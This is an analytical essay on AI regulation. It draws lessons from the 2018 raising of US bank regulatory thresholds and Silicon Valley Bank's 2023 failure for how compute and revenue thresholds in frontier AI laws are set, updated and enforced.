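Five domestic banks were in the group that left at once and 11 were in the middle group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. The act reversed the default for those 11. A bank with $200 billion in assets had been subject to the standards automatically, but now it was exempt unless the Fed made a finding to justify applying them.

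An increase was overdue, but this one was far larger than economic growth could explain. The US economy was about 37% bigger in dollar terms in 2018 than in 2010, so a threshold that grew with it would have been about $69 billion. At the growth rate since 2010, a little under 5% a year, that threshold would reach $250 billion in the 2040s.

### The tailoring rule

The Fed used its choice in October 2019. Its "tailoring rule" sorted large banks into four categories.

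| Category | Banks covered |
|---|---|
| I | The eight American banks on the list of global systemically important banks |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in non-bank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion to $250 billion |

The Fed therefore kept some requirements for the middle group. Category IV banks still had to manage liquidity and test themselves against cash shortages, and they took the Fed's stress test, though only every second year. They could leave some unrealised losses out of their capital, and they were exempt from the main liquidity ratio unless they relied heavily on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other financial companies.

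Four members of the Fed's board voted for the rule, including Michelle Bowman, who now leads the Fed's bank supervision. Lael Brainard voted against it, objecting that it went further than the 2018 act required and weakened core safeguards.

The extra measures in the table were a sensible answer to the complaint that size alone is a crude test. But they mostly tracked the weaknesses of 2008, when banks that relied on wholesale lenders lost their funding. None of them measured how much of a bank's deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, or how much the bank would lose if interest rates rose.

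### Silicon Valley Bank crosses the lines

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Investors poured money into start-ups in 2020 and 2021. The start-ups deposited it at the bank, which put much of it into long-term bonds.

| End of year | Assets | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $51 billion | Just above the old line |
| 2018 | $57 billion | Released by the 2018 act |
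| 2019 | $71 billion | Below the new $100 billion line |
| 2020 | $116 billion | Above $100 billion, but its four-quarter average was still below |
| 2021 | $211 billion | Category IV, with transition periods running |
| 2022 | $212 billion | Category IV, with its first Fed stress test due in 2024 |

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in the two years to the end of 2021, growing about 72% a year. The rules were designed for slower growth. They assigned a bank to a category based on its average assets over four quarters, which keeps one unusual month from moving a bank in or out of a category but also delays the rules for a bank that is growing fast. The new duties then came with transition periods, and the Fed stress-tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so the bank's first test would have come in 2024, about three years after it entered the category.

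When the bank changed category, it also changed supervisors. *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve's summary of the April 2023 review by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, says the new team needed considerable time for its first assessments. The team inherited good ratings from when the bank was smaller, which made downgrades harder. Supervisors had rated the bank's liquidity "strong" from 2017 to 2021 while giving it the limited reviews meant for smaller firms.

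A separate trigger, set at $50 billion in wholesale funding, took effect no faster. The bank crossed that threshold in December 2022 and failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve review, it would not have had to meet the resulting reduced liquidity requirement until the start of the fourth quarter of 2023.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which reduced the market value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. Start-ups were also raising less money and drawing down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and that it planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after that. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to more than four-fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022, which were roughly $173 billion. About 94%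 of its deposits were uninsured, so customers who waited risked losing money.

### An exception for a bank below the line

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally choose the cheapest way to resolve it, which usually means uninsured depositors bear some of the losses. An exception for systemic risk requires two-thirds majorities of the boards of both the FDIC and the Fed, and a decision by the Treasury Secretary after consulting the President.

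On 12 March the government used the exception for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets and failed the same day. All depositors at both banks got their money. The FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion.

Neither bank was near the $250 billion line. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* quotes Barr as writing that the failure had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework". If the danger came from many banks having similar losses at the same time, as a defender of the line could argue, no single bank's size would have revealed it. That is a fair point, but it is a reason not to rely on size at all, whether the line is $250 billion or lower.

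### What the older rules would have done

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. If a bank would lose $100, the full rule requires it to hold $100 of these assets, and the reduced rule requires $70.

The Federal Reserve review found that Silicon Valley Bank would have comfortably met the reduced requirement in the months before it failed. Under the full rule that would have applied before tailoring, the review estimated that the bank would have fallen short of the required amount by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023.

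The full rule might still not have saved the bank. Its cash and bonds came to about $130 billion, so the February gap can't have been more than about $27 billion, while depositors were on course to withdraw over $140 billion in two days. The consultancy FedFin (2023), summarising the review, adds that the ratio would not have fallen into the high-risk range, because of how the rule treats uninsured deposits. The full rule would have helped earlier, because a bank that falls short has to tell its supervisor and fix the problem, and in mid-2022 Silicon Valley Bank might still have been able to raise money calmly.

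The older capital rules would have counted only a small part of the bank's unrealised losses on bonds. They would have included losses on bonds it was willing to sell, which were about $2.5 billion before tax at the end of 2022. Neither the older nor the newer rules counted losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, which were about $15 billion, roughly as large as its entire equity.

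An earlier stress test might not have exposed the problem either. The Fed's severe scenario in 2022 was a deep recession in which interest rates fell, but Silicon Valley Bank was vulnerable to rising rates. The bank had also failed its own internal liquidity tests and, according to the Fed's summary, responded to some bad results by changing the assumptions behind its measurements. It therefore probably would not have changed course after a bad stress test result.

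### Rules or supervisors

Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors, who were slow to see the problems and to insist that the bank fix them, and finally the tailoring rule and an accompanying change in supervisory policy. The review said that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Examiners noted weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's handling of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. They were planning to downgrade the bank's rating when it failed. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

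Critics think the review was too lenient toward the Fed. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but disputes the blame placed on the 2018 reform. It points instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) also put responsibility "first and foremost" on the bank's management, then turned to where supervision had gone wrong. But rising rates hit every bank, and most survived. Stricter rules for middle-sized banks are partly meant to ensure that they can withstand such increases.

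In September 2026 the Fed announced initial findings from a second review, by the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the review's main conclusion, that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Starling blamed a culture in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. It was also unclear who had the authority to act. Bowman, who presented the findings, said the 2018 tailoring mandate had not caused the delays.

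This partly contradicts Barr's review, which found that supervisors had hesitated to bring forward standards meant for large banks because of signals from policymakers. Bowman pointed out that Randal Quarles, the former vice chair responsible for that policy, had left in October 2021. His departure is weak evidence, because the policy and the rule both remained in place after he left.

Both reviews came from officials with a stake in the findings. Barr favoured stricter rules and was investigating an institution he helped to run. Bowman, who commissioned the second review, had voted for the tailoring rule and has not released the full text. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so it may contain little new evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt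 to rewrite history before further deregulation.

The two reviews conflict less than the debate about them suggests. Starling's finding concerns why supervisors were slow, while much of Barr's case is that the rules required less, and both can be true. Supervisors could have forced repairs under the weaker rules, and stricter rules would have forced some repairs even with timid supervisors. The higher threshold seems to have contributed to the failure, but less than poor management and slow supervision did. Nobody can show that the bank would have survived under the old threshold.

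### Banks that stop growing at the line

A threshold can also influence how much banks choose to grow. A law firm suggested in a 2018 commentary on Mondaq that regional banks might have limited their growth to avoid the stricter rules, but it offered no data.

Bank sizes provide better evidence of what the rules cost. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), by the economists Alvero, Ando and Xiao, examines how American banks bunched just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds. A bank that limits its growth to stay below a threshold gives up profit, so the amount of bunching indicates how costly banks expect the rules to be. The estimated cost was substantial, but well below what banks had reported. A legislature setting a threshold should probably assume that compliance will cost less than companies say.

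New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under the $50 billion threshold for years. After the threshold rose, it bought another bank and then much of what was left of Signature Bank, which took it past $100 billion in 2023. In January 2024 it cut its dividend and set aside more money, partly to meet the rules for its new category, and its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day.

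Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in assets without pausing at the $100 billion threshold, because its customers were depositing money faster than it could use it. A threshold seems to restrain banks that grow gradually, but not those that grow very quickly, which supervisors have the most reason to worry about.

### Raising the lines again

After the failure, regulators proposed stricter capital rules that would have made banks above $100 billion count more of their unrealised losses. They never finalised that version. By 2026 the discussion had returned to raising thresholds.

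In June, Bautzer (2026) reported in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* that banks hoped regulators would index the thresholds to economic growth. The same month, Walker (2026) named American Express and Deutsche Bank's American business among the biggest potential beneficiaries in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*. On 22 September, Williams (2026) reported in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* that Senator Katie Britt had prepared a bill to index bank thresholds. In October, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

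Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed was developing a proposal to adjust the fixed dollar amounts in its own regulations every five years. Some had not changed in four decades, and Bowman argued that a bank whose relative size and risk stay the same shouldn't face heavier rules just because prices have risen and the economy has grown. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* describes the plan as mainly relief for small banks. It is unclear whether the plan would cover the tailoring categories. The Fed can change those itself, but only Congress can raise the $250 billion threshold in the statute.

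Indexing is a good idea in principle, but the choice of index matters. The 2010 act also contained a threshold indexed to consumer prices. Some consumer lending rules exempt loans above a set amount, which started at $50,000 and will be $76,300 in 2027, according to EconoTimes. If Congress had tied the $50 billion bank threshold to the same index, it would be about $76 billion in 2027. It would already have passed $100 billion if Congress had tied it to the size of the economy.

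Silicon Valley Bank would have crossed the threshold earlier under either index. A threshold tied to prices would have been about $57 billion in 2019, when the bank had $71 billion in assets. A threshold tied to the size of the economy would have been about $72 billion, so the bank would have crossed it early in 2020. A slowly rising threshold would not have stopped the bank from growing, but the transition periods would have started at least a year sooner.

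### Lessons for AI thresholds

Congress raised the bank threshold in a year without bank failures, when the rules had visible costs but little visible benefit. The Fed is considering new increases less than four years after Silicon Valley Bank's failure required emergency measures. AI thresholds will probably face similar pressure whenever a year or two passes without a serious incident. A formula for updating the threshold would reduce that pressure, because companies couldn't use every overdue correction to argue for a much larger increase. In 2018, Congress responded to a fair complaint about the treatment of banks with $50 billion in assets by also releasing banks four times that size from the rules.

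The Fed's power over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion resembles the European Commission's power to designate an AI model below the compute threshold. Both exist to cover dangerous cases that fall below a numerical threshold. The Fed used its power to write light rules for the whole group, but never imposed the full standards on Silicon Valley Bank, although it could have done so for that bank alone. If Starling is right about why, a legislature shouldn't expect much from a discretionary power over individual companies. An official who uses it wrongly has to answer a complaint from a well-funded company, whereas the blame for doing nothing comes only if something goes wrong and is shared with many others.

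One remedy is a statute that requires the regulator to review every company between two thresholds each year and publish its reasons for leaving any of them out. Another is to apply the duties to these companies by default and let the regulator grant exemptions, so that a company stays covered if the regulator does nothing.

Phase-ins are harder to justify in a fast-growing industry. A company growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did would become five times larger during a three-year transition. The largest AI training runs grow fivefold in one year. American AI laws have shorter delays, such as the lag from judging a developer by the previous calendar year's revenue and, in Illinois, another 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

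A drafter could keep a transition period for companies that slightly exceed a threshold and cancel it for those that reach twice the threshold. That rule would have ended Silicon Valley Bank's transition around the end of 2021, 14 months before the bank failed and in time for the 2022 stress test. The bank might well have passed that test, because its scenario had interest rates falling.

The bank's size was also a poor measure of its fragility. Two banks with $200 billion in assets can differ greatly in fragility if one holds mostly insured household deposits and the other mostly uninsured deposits from companies that share the same investors. Training compute has the same weakness as a measure of an AI model's danger, and adding a second measure helps only if it captures something relevant to that danger. The Fed had four extra measures, and the bank crossed the threshold for only one of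 them early enough to have any formal effect. The revenue tests in American AI laws measure danger no better.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Size is a better measure of potential harm for banks than for AI models. When a very large bank fails, it does more damage than a small one would, whatever the cause, because more people and companies depend on it. A small AI model that can help someone make a pathogen may be just as dangerous as a large one with the same ability, and it is easier to copy.

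Regulators also know how large a bank is. Banks report their assets every quarter, auditors check the figures, and examiners can inspect the books. Nobody disputed that Silicon Valley Bank had $211 billion in assets. For training compute, regulators mostly rely on the developer's estimate.

A bank below the threshold is still heavily regulated. Silicon Valley Bank had capital requirements, deposit insurance and federal examiners at every size, and the examiners were noting weaknesses in its risk management before it reached Category IV. Crossing the threshold only made supervision stricter. In California, by contrast, a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53. An error in setting an AI threshold therefore leaves a larger gap than Congress's 2018 increase in the bank threshold, if that increase was an error.

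The government could also limit the damage after the bank failed. It closed the bank on a Friday, promised on Sunday to protect every depositor, and gave customers access to their money on Monday. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, there is no equivalent of deposit insurance.

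## Who holds the discretion, and clauses that limit it

Congress chose the $250 billion bank threshold, but the Federal Reserve decided how strictly to regulate the banks below it, and its examiners decided how hard to press Silicon Valley Bank. Critics can object that any law built on a trigger similarly divides the decision about when to regulate among officials and companies that voters can't easily remove, instead of the legislature making it. Even with a number in the statute, people still have to measure, declare that a company has crossed the threshold, grant exceptions and decide when the number should change.

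### Who holds each power

The table shows who makes these decisions under three existing regimes and one bill. The federal column follows the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill wouldn't override stronger state laws.

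| Power | European Union | California | FRONTIER Act | US bank law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Developer | Developer | Developer | Bank, with auditors and examiners checking |
| Declaring a crossing | Developer, or the Commission by designation | Developer | Developer | Follows from the bank's reported assets |
| Granting exceptions | Commission, if the developer rebuts the presumption | Nobody, though the Attorney General can choose not to sue | Under Secretary, only by raising a threshold for everyone | Federal Reserve, by tailoring the standards |
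| Covering cases below the threshold | Commission | Nobody | Nobody, apart from some models trained on a restricted model's outputs | Federal Reserve, for banks above $100 billion |
| Moving the threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Legislature | Under Secretary upwards, Congress either way | Congress |
| Writing the detailed duties | Legislature, with a voluntary code | Developer, in its own framework | Under Secretary sets minimums, developer writes the rest | Federal Reserve |

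California's legislature gave officials the least power over coverage, and much of the discretion it withheld from them went to companies. Each developer counts its own compute, decides whether the law covers it, and writes the safety framework that it must then follow.

SB 1047 explicitly gave developers some discretion over whether the law covered them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, its $100 million cost test used the average market price of cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A training run of 56 million chip-hours costs $98 million at $1.75 an hour and about $104 million at $1.85, so two developers who averaged the same market's prices differently could reach opposite conclusions about whether they were covered. A regulator who disagreed with a developer's estimate would have had to show that it was unreasonable, which is harder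 than showing that a better one existed.

Measurement will involve more judgement as AI takes over research. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a new model below the threshold. A statute could cover the new model because of its origins or exclude it, and the answer might depend on how much human researchers contributed. If the statute doesn't address this, the developer will be the first to decide whether the new model is covered.

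The FRONTIER Act would spread discretion more widely. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Under Secretary licenses. These organisations would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House text defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

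Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people, which is ten expected deaths, and will save 11 lives by speeding up medical research. Comparing expected deaths with lives saved favours the model. A verifier that gave extra weight to catastrophes would reach the opposite conclusion, and the definition seems to permit both approaches. The compute threshold helps determine who must hire a verifier, but the verifier's view of acceptable risk could matter much more.

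### Fixing the content early or late

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when they get their content. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, has its content before people act, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court interprets it after a crash.

A rule costs more to write than a standard because the lawmaker must work out the answer in advance, but it costs less to apply. It therefore saves money when the same situation comes up often. Suppose an agency spends $2 million on research and consultation to choose a sound compute threshold, and judging models one at a time costs $100,000 more per model than applying the threshold. The threshold saves money if it lasts long enough to cover more than 20 models. That takes 16 months at 15 new frontier models a year, and three months at 80 a year.

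Those costs are invented, but the relationship doesn't depend on them. A rule becomes more economical than a standard as the number of models it applies to grows, but less so the faster it goes out of date. Frontier AI has many models and changes quickly, so the economics don't settle which to use.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can fit badly because it is simple rather than because it was set in advance. President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were rules set in advance, and the second needed only one extra clause to cover specialised models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation.

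An updating clause falls between a fixed rule and a standard. If an agency changes the threshold before a developer starts training, the developer still knows the rule in advance, even though the legislature didn't choose the number. When the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, it usually does so after examining the existing model, which is closer to applying a standard. Both arrangements give up some democratic control, but only designation makes it hard for a developer to know beforehand whether the law will apply to its model.

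### Procedure, and who uses it

In a 1987 article, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that administrative procedures are one of the main ways legislatures control a power after delegating it. Legislators can't follow every decision an agency makes, and correcting a bad one takes a new law, which the original majority may no longer have the votes to pass. So they set procedures in advance. Public notice gives affected groups time to complain to legislators before a decision takes effect. Rules about evidence and participation can also favour the groups that the majority wanted to protect.

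This account fits AI thresholds well. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering thresholds protects small developers from a later official who wants to regulate them. The EU's objection period gives governments time to hear from their own companies. But these protections work only when someone notices a decision and has the means to contest it. A company notices when a new threshold brings it under the law, whereas people who might be harmed by an exempt model may never learn that it exists. The Commission's choice to leave its threshold unchanged produced no formal decision that anyone could contest.

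The procedures also favour organised industries. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now known as regulatory capture. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments influenced the final rules but other comments didn't.

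That isn't enough to prove capture, because businesses may have had better information. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* sets a stricter test: the industry must have deliberately pushed policy away from the public interest. By that test, the 2002 increase in the computer export threshold is suspicious, but capture is unproven. An industry letter prompted the increase and the evidence was thin, but some officials sincerely believed that the controls no longer worked.

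The FRONTIER Act has several protections against capture, mostly aimed at the verifiers. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, which is a kind of updating clause for tests. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says GAO would report every year on the verifiers' independence. The July text has no similar outside review of the official who can raise the thresholds, although companies would gain more from influencing that official than any one verifier.

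### What officials do without a statute

Officials and companies also have discretion when there is no threshold, usually with fewer limits, and this is the best reply to the objection. The United States had no federal frontier AI statute in 2026, but according to CSIS, its government issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

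The second measure gave developers less than four weeks from that report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have at least a year after enactment to arrange its first audit, or 90 days after it first qualified as large, whichever came later. It could also anticipate the duty, because the bill totals AI spending over the previous 36 months on the first day of each month. A developer that starts spending $40 million a month reaches the $1 billion threshold after 25 months, so it could budget for an auditor two years ahead if it expected to meet the revenue test too.

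A statute could also limit discretion that officials already have. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. For each order, the Secretary of Commerce would have to give a reason that a court could examine, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the stated conditions or the risk had passed. Congress would receive every order.

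Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) answered this objection in its comments on a draft of the California report by comparing thresholds to speed limits. Nobody can prove that 65 miles an hour is right and 66 is wrong, but drivers and police still benefit from having a number.

The reply is convincing only if the statute actually limits discretion. A statute that lets an agency act "when necessary", with no criteria or schedule, gives developers little more certainty than no statute. The reply also doesn't address the complaint about companies, which keep much of the discretion in California even though the threshold there is clear.

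### How companies respond to a threshold

Companies can also change their behaviour in response to a threshold. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many employment duties begin when a company has 50 employees. These include setting up a health and safety committee and, before large layoffs, drawing up a formal plan to help the workers. In a 2016 article, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that more than twice as many had 49 employees as had 50.

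The estimate of what the duties cost starts from a model in which better managers run larger firms. Without the regulation, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. The data have a bulge just below 50 and a gap just above it, because some managers who could profitably run a somewhat larger firm stop at 49. The sizes of the bulge and the gap indicate how much managers will give up to avoid the duties.

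They estimated that the regulations cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages couldn't fully adjust, and 1.3% if they could. The clustering is plain in the data, but more than half of the larger estimate depends on the assumption about wages.

Some of the clustering may also come from firms with 50 or more workers reporting 49. French statisticians reported in 2010 that the clustering was much weaker in payroll records than in tax returns, where firms state their own headcount. Similar misreporting could occur under AI laws, because developers report their own compute.

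France later changed the rule so that many duties apply only after a company has exceeded the threshold for five calendar years in a row, which gives a growing company less reason to stop hiring. A five-year buffer would be useless for AI, because training runs growing fivefold a year would be 3,125 times larger by the time the duties began.

Developers may arrange their training to stay under a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note this incentive and expect regulators to respond with audits that burden companies without making anyone safer, but they offer no data on what developers actually do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* connects the risk to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it.

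Nobody has shown that AI models cluster below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and the public data are too imprecise to show whether they do. When Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, its average error is large enough that a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations could appear anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The French economists could see a difference of one employee across a whole population of firms, while AI researchers have a few dozen large models and would need exact figures from the developers to detect clustering.

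Developers probably have little incentive for now to stay below 10^26 operations. Doing so spares them from publishing a transparency report and reporting incidents, but it may mean accepting a less capable model, which is a poor trade for a company spending $100 million on a training run. The incentive would grow if California attached heavier duties to the same threshold, so developers' behaviour under light duties wouldn't reliably predict their response to heavier ones.

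### Deadlines and what happens when officials miss them

A deadline has little effect unless the statute also specifies what happens when someone misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI had staff for 24 evaluations a year and there were 40 new models to evaluate, 16 could be released without a completed evaluation. A legislature could therefore weaken this law without amending it, by cutting CAISI's budget.

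If developers had to wait for CAISI to finish its review, a slow or hostile agency could block any model by doing nothing. To make it easier to hold someone responsible for inaction, a statute could allow one extension, say 30 days, with published reasons, and then require a named senior official to approve or refuse the release.

The same issue arises when a law needs an agency to define its terms. Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. SB 1047's fallback to its original threshold would have avoided such a gap, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar protection. After a year, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks covering topics listed in the statute, even if the Under Secretary's minimum requirements were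 late.

Congress has considered several ways to change an AI threshold. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have covered some of the most capable models, and the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended any changes to that definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. Under a 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

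| Procedure | Who has to act | Result if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's updating clause | State agency | The original threshold stays |
| 2025 bill's definition | Congress | The Secretary's proposal has no effect |
| Computer export notification level | Congress | The President's new number takes effect |
| Proposed CAISI testing framework | CAISI | The developer may release the model |

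Congress usually doesn't act, so the last column matters more than the formal division of powers. The 2025 bill and the computer export law both let the executive propose a number and Congress reject it, but the number changed repeatedly under the export law and would almost never change under the bill.

A legislature worried about an inactive agency could make the update automatic. For example, the threshold could reset each January to one tenth of the largest known training run, unless the agency had published reasons by December for keeping the old number. If the largest run were 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26. An agency that knew of a dangerous model at 2 × 10^26 could publish its reasons and keep the old, lower threshold, so officials could still catch cases that the formula misses.

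*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a rule that would cover models by default. American chemicals law treats any substance that isn't on an official list as new, and new substances face extra requirements. An AI statute could similarly treat a model as frontier until a regulator had studied it enough to understand its risks. If the regulator did nothing, the duties would stay in place. But developers of harmless models would have to comply while the regulator worked through its backlog, and they would probably lobby for more regulatory staff or a weaker law.

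### Bounds, reasons and expiry dates

With upper and lower bounds on a threshold, companies and the public know how far an official could move it. The FRONTIER Act sets only a lower bound on its compute threshold, so the official could in theory raise the threshold until the act covered nobody, subject to the bill's criteria and the courts. A fixed upper bound would prevent that but would soon be outdated. If the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 operations and that figure grew fivefold a year, it would pass an upper bound of 10^28 in less than two years. Bounds set as a share of the largest run's compute, such as 1% and 50%, would stay relevant longer, but they would depend on developers disclosing that run's size.

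Published reasons reveal inaction only on the question the official has to answer. In the FRONTIER Act's regular reviews, that question is "whether an increase is warranted". An official who believed the threshold was already too high could answer no without disclosing that belief. Congress could fix this by adding a few words that require the official to say whether the threshold should go up or down and to report any tests of models just below it.

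An AI law could let anyone petition the agency for a different threshold and require an answer within 90 days. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the EPA had to justify its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars with reasons based on the statute. Under the same rule, a court wouldn't choose the AI threshold, but it could reject a refusal based on politics or convenience.

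Expiry dates return the decision to the legislature but risk ending the law. A narrower version would apply only to the agency's changes. Suppose an agency raises a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, and the new number expires after two years unless the agency renews it with fresh reasons. If the agency does nothing, the threshold returns to 10^26 and more companies face duties. Those companies have lawyers and lobbyists who would remind the agency of the deadline. It is safer for a missed deadline to burden companies that can complain than a public that may not notice.

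The length of advance notice should depend on what is changing. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait does little for a company that the law will no longer cover, and mainly helps outsiders who want to object or sue. Companies need notice when a law first covers them, but too much notice can be dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, would let CAISI limit how fast companies' models improve. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, and lawmakers could also make simple duties, such as reporting a large training run, take effect that quickly.

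### Reviews that produce their own evidence

Scheduled reviews need new evidence. Planned adaptive regulation is the idea that a government should schedule changes to a rule and arrange for research to inform them. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveys American environmental, health and safety rules from this perspective. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) summarises a 2016 conference that considered the approach for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and other fields.

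American limits on particle pollution are a long-running example. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years, starting by the end of 1980. Nine reviews of the particle standard were due by the end of 2020, but the EPA completed five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. The first four changed the standard and the fifth left it unchanged, though the EPA tightened it in 2024 after a change of administration.

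When the EPA finished a review, it usually changed the rule. But it often missed the deadline, and the American Lung Association had to sue to get a court-ordered schedule for the 1997 decision. An annual AI review delayed in the same proportion would happen about every 22 months. In that time, training runs growing fivefold a year would become roughly 18 times larger. Air pollution is also an easier case for scheduled review, because the health effects of particles don't change every few months.

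The research mattered as much as the schedule. The 1997 standard relied heavily on two large studies whose results industry disputed. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers both fund, arranged an independent reanalysis that largely confirmed the results in 2000. Later reviews could build on this jointly funded evidence.

The equivalent for an AI threshold would be a yearly budget for testing models just below it, including small models distilled from larger ones. Those tests would show whether any dangerous models fell below the threshold. Without them, the official conducting the review would rely mostly on developers' compute figures and industry comments.
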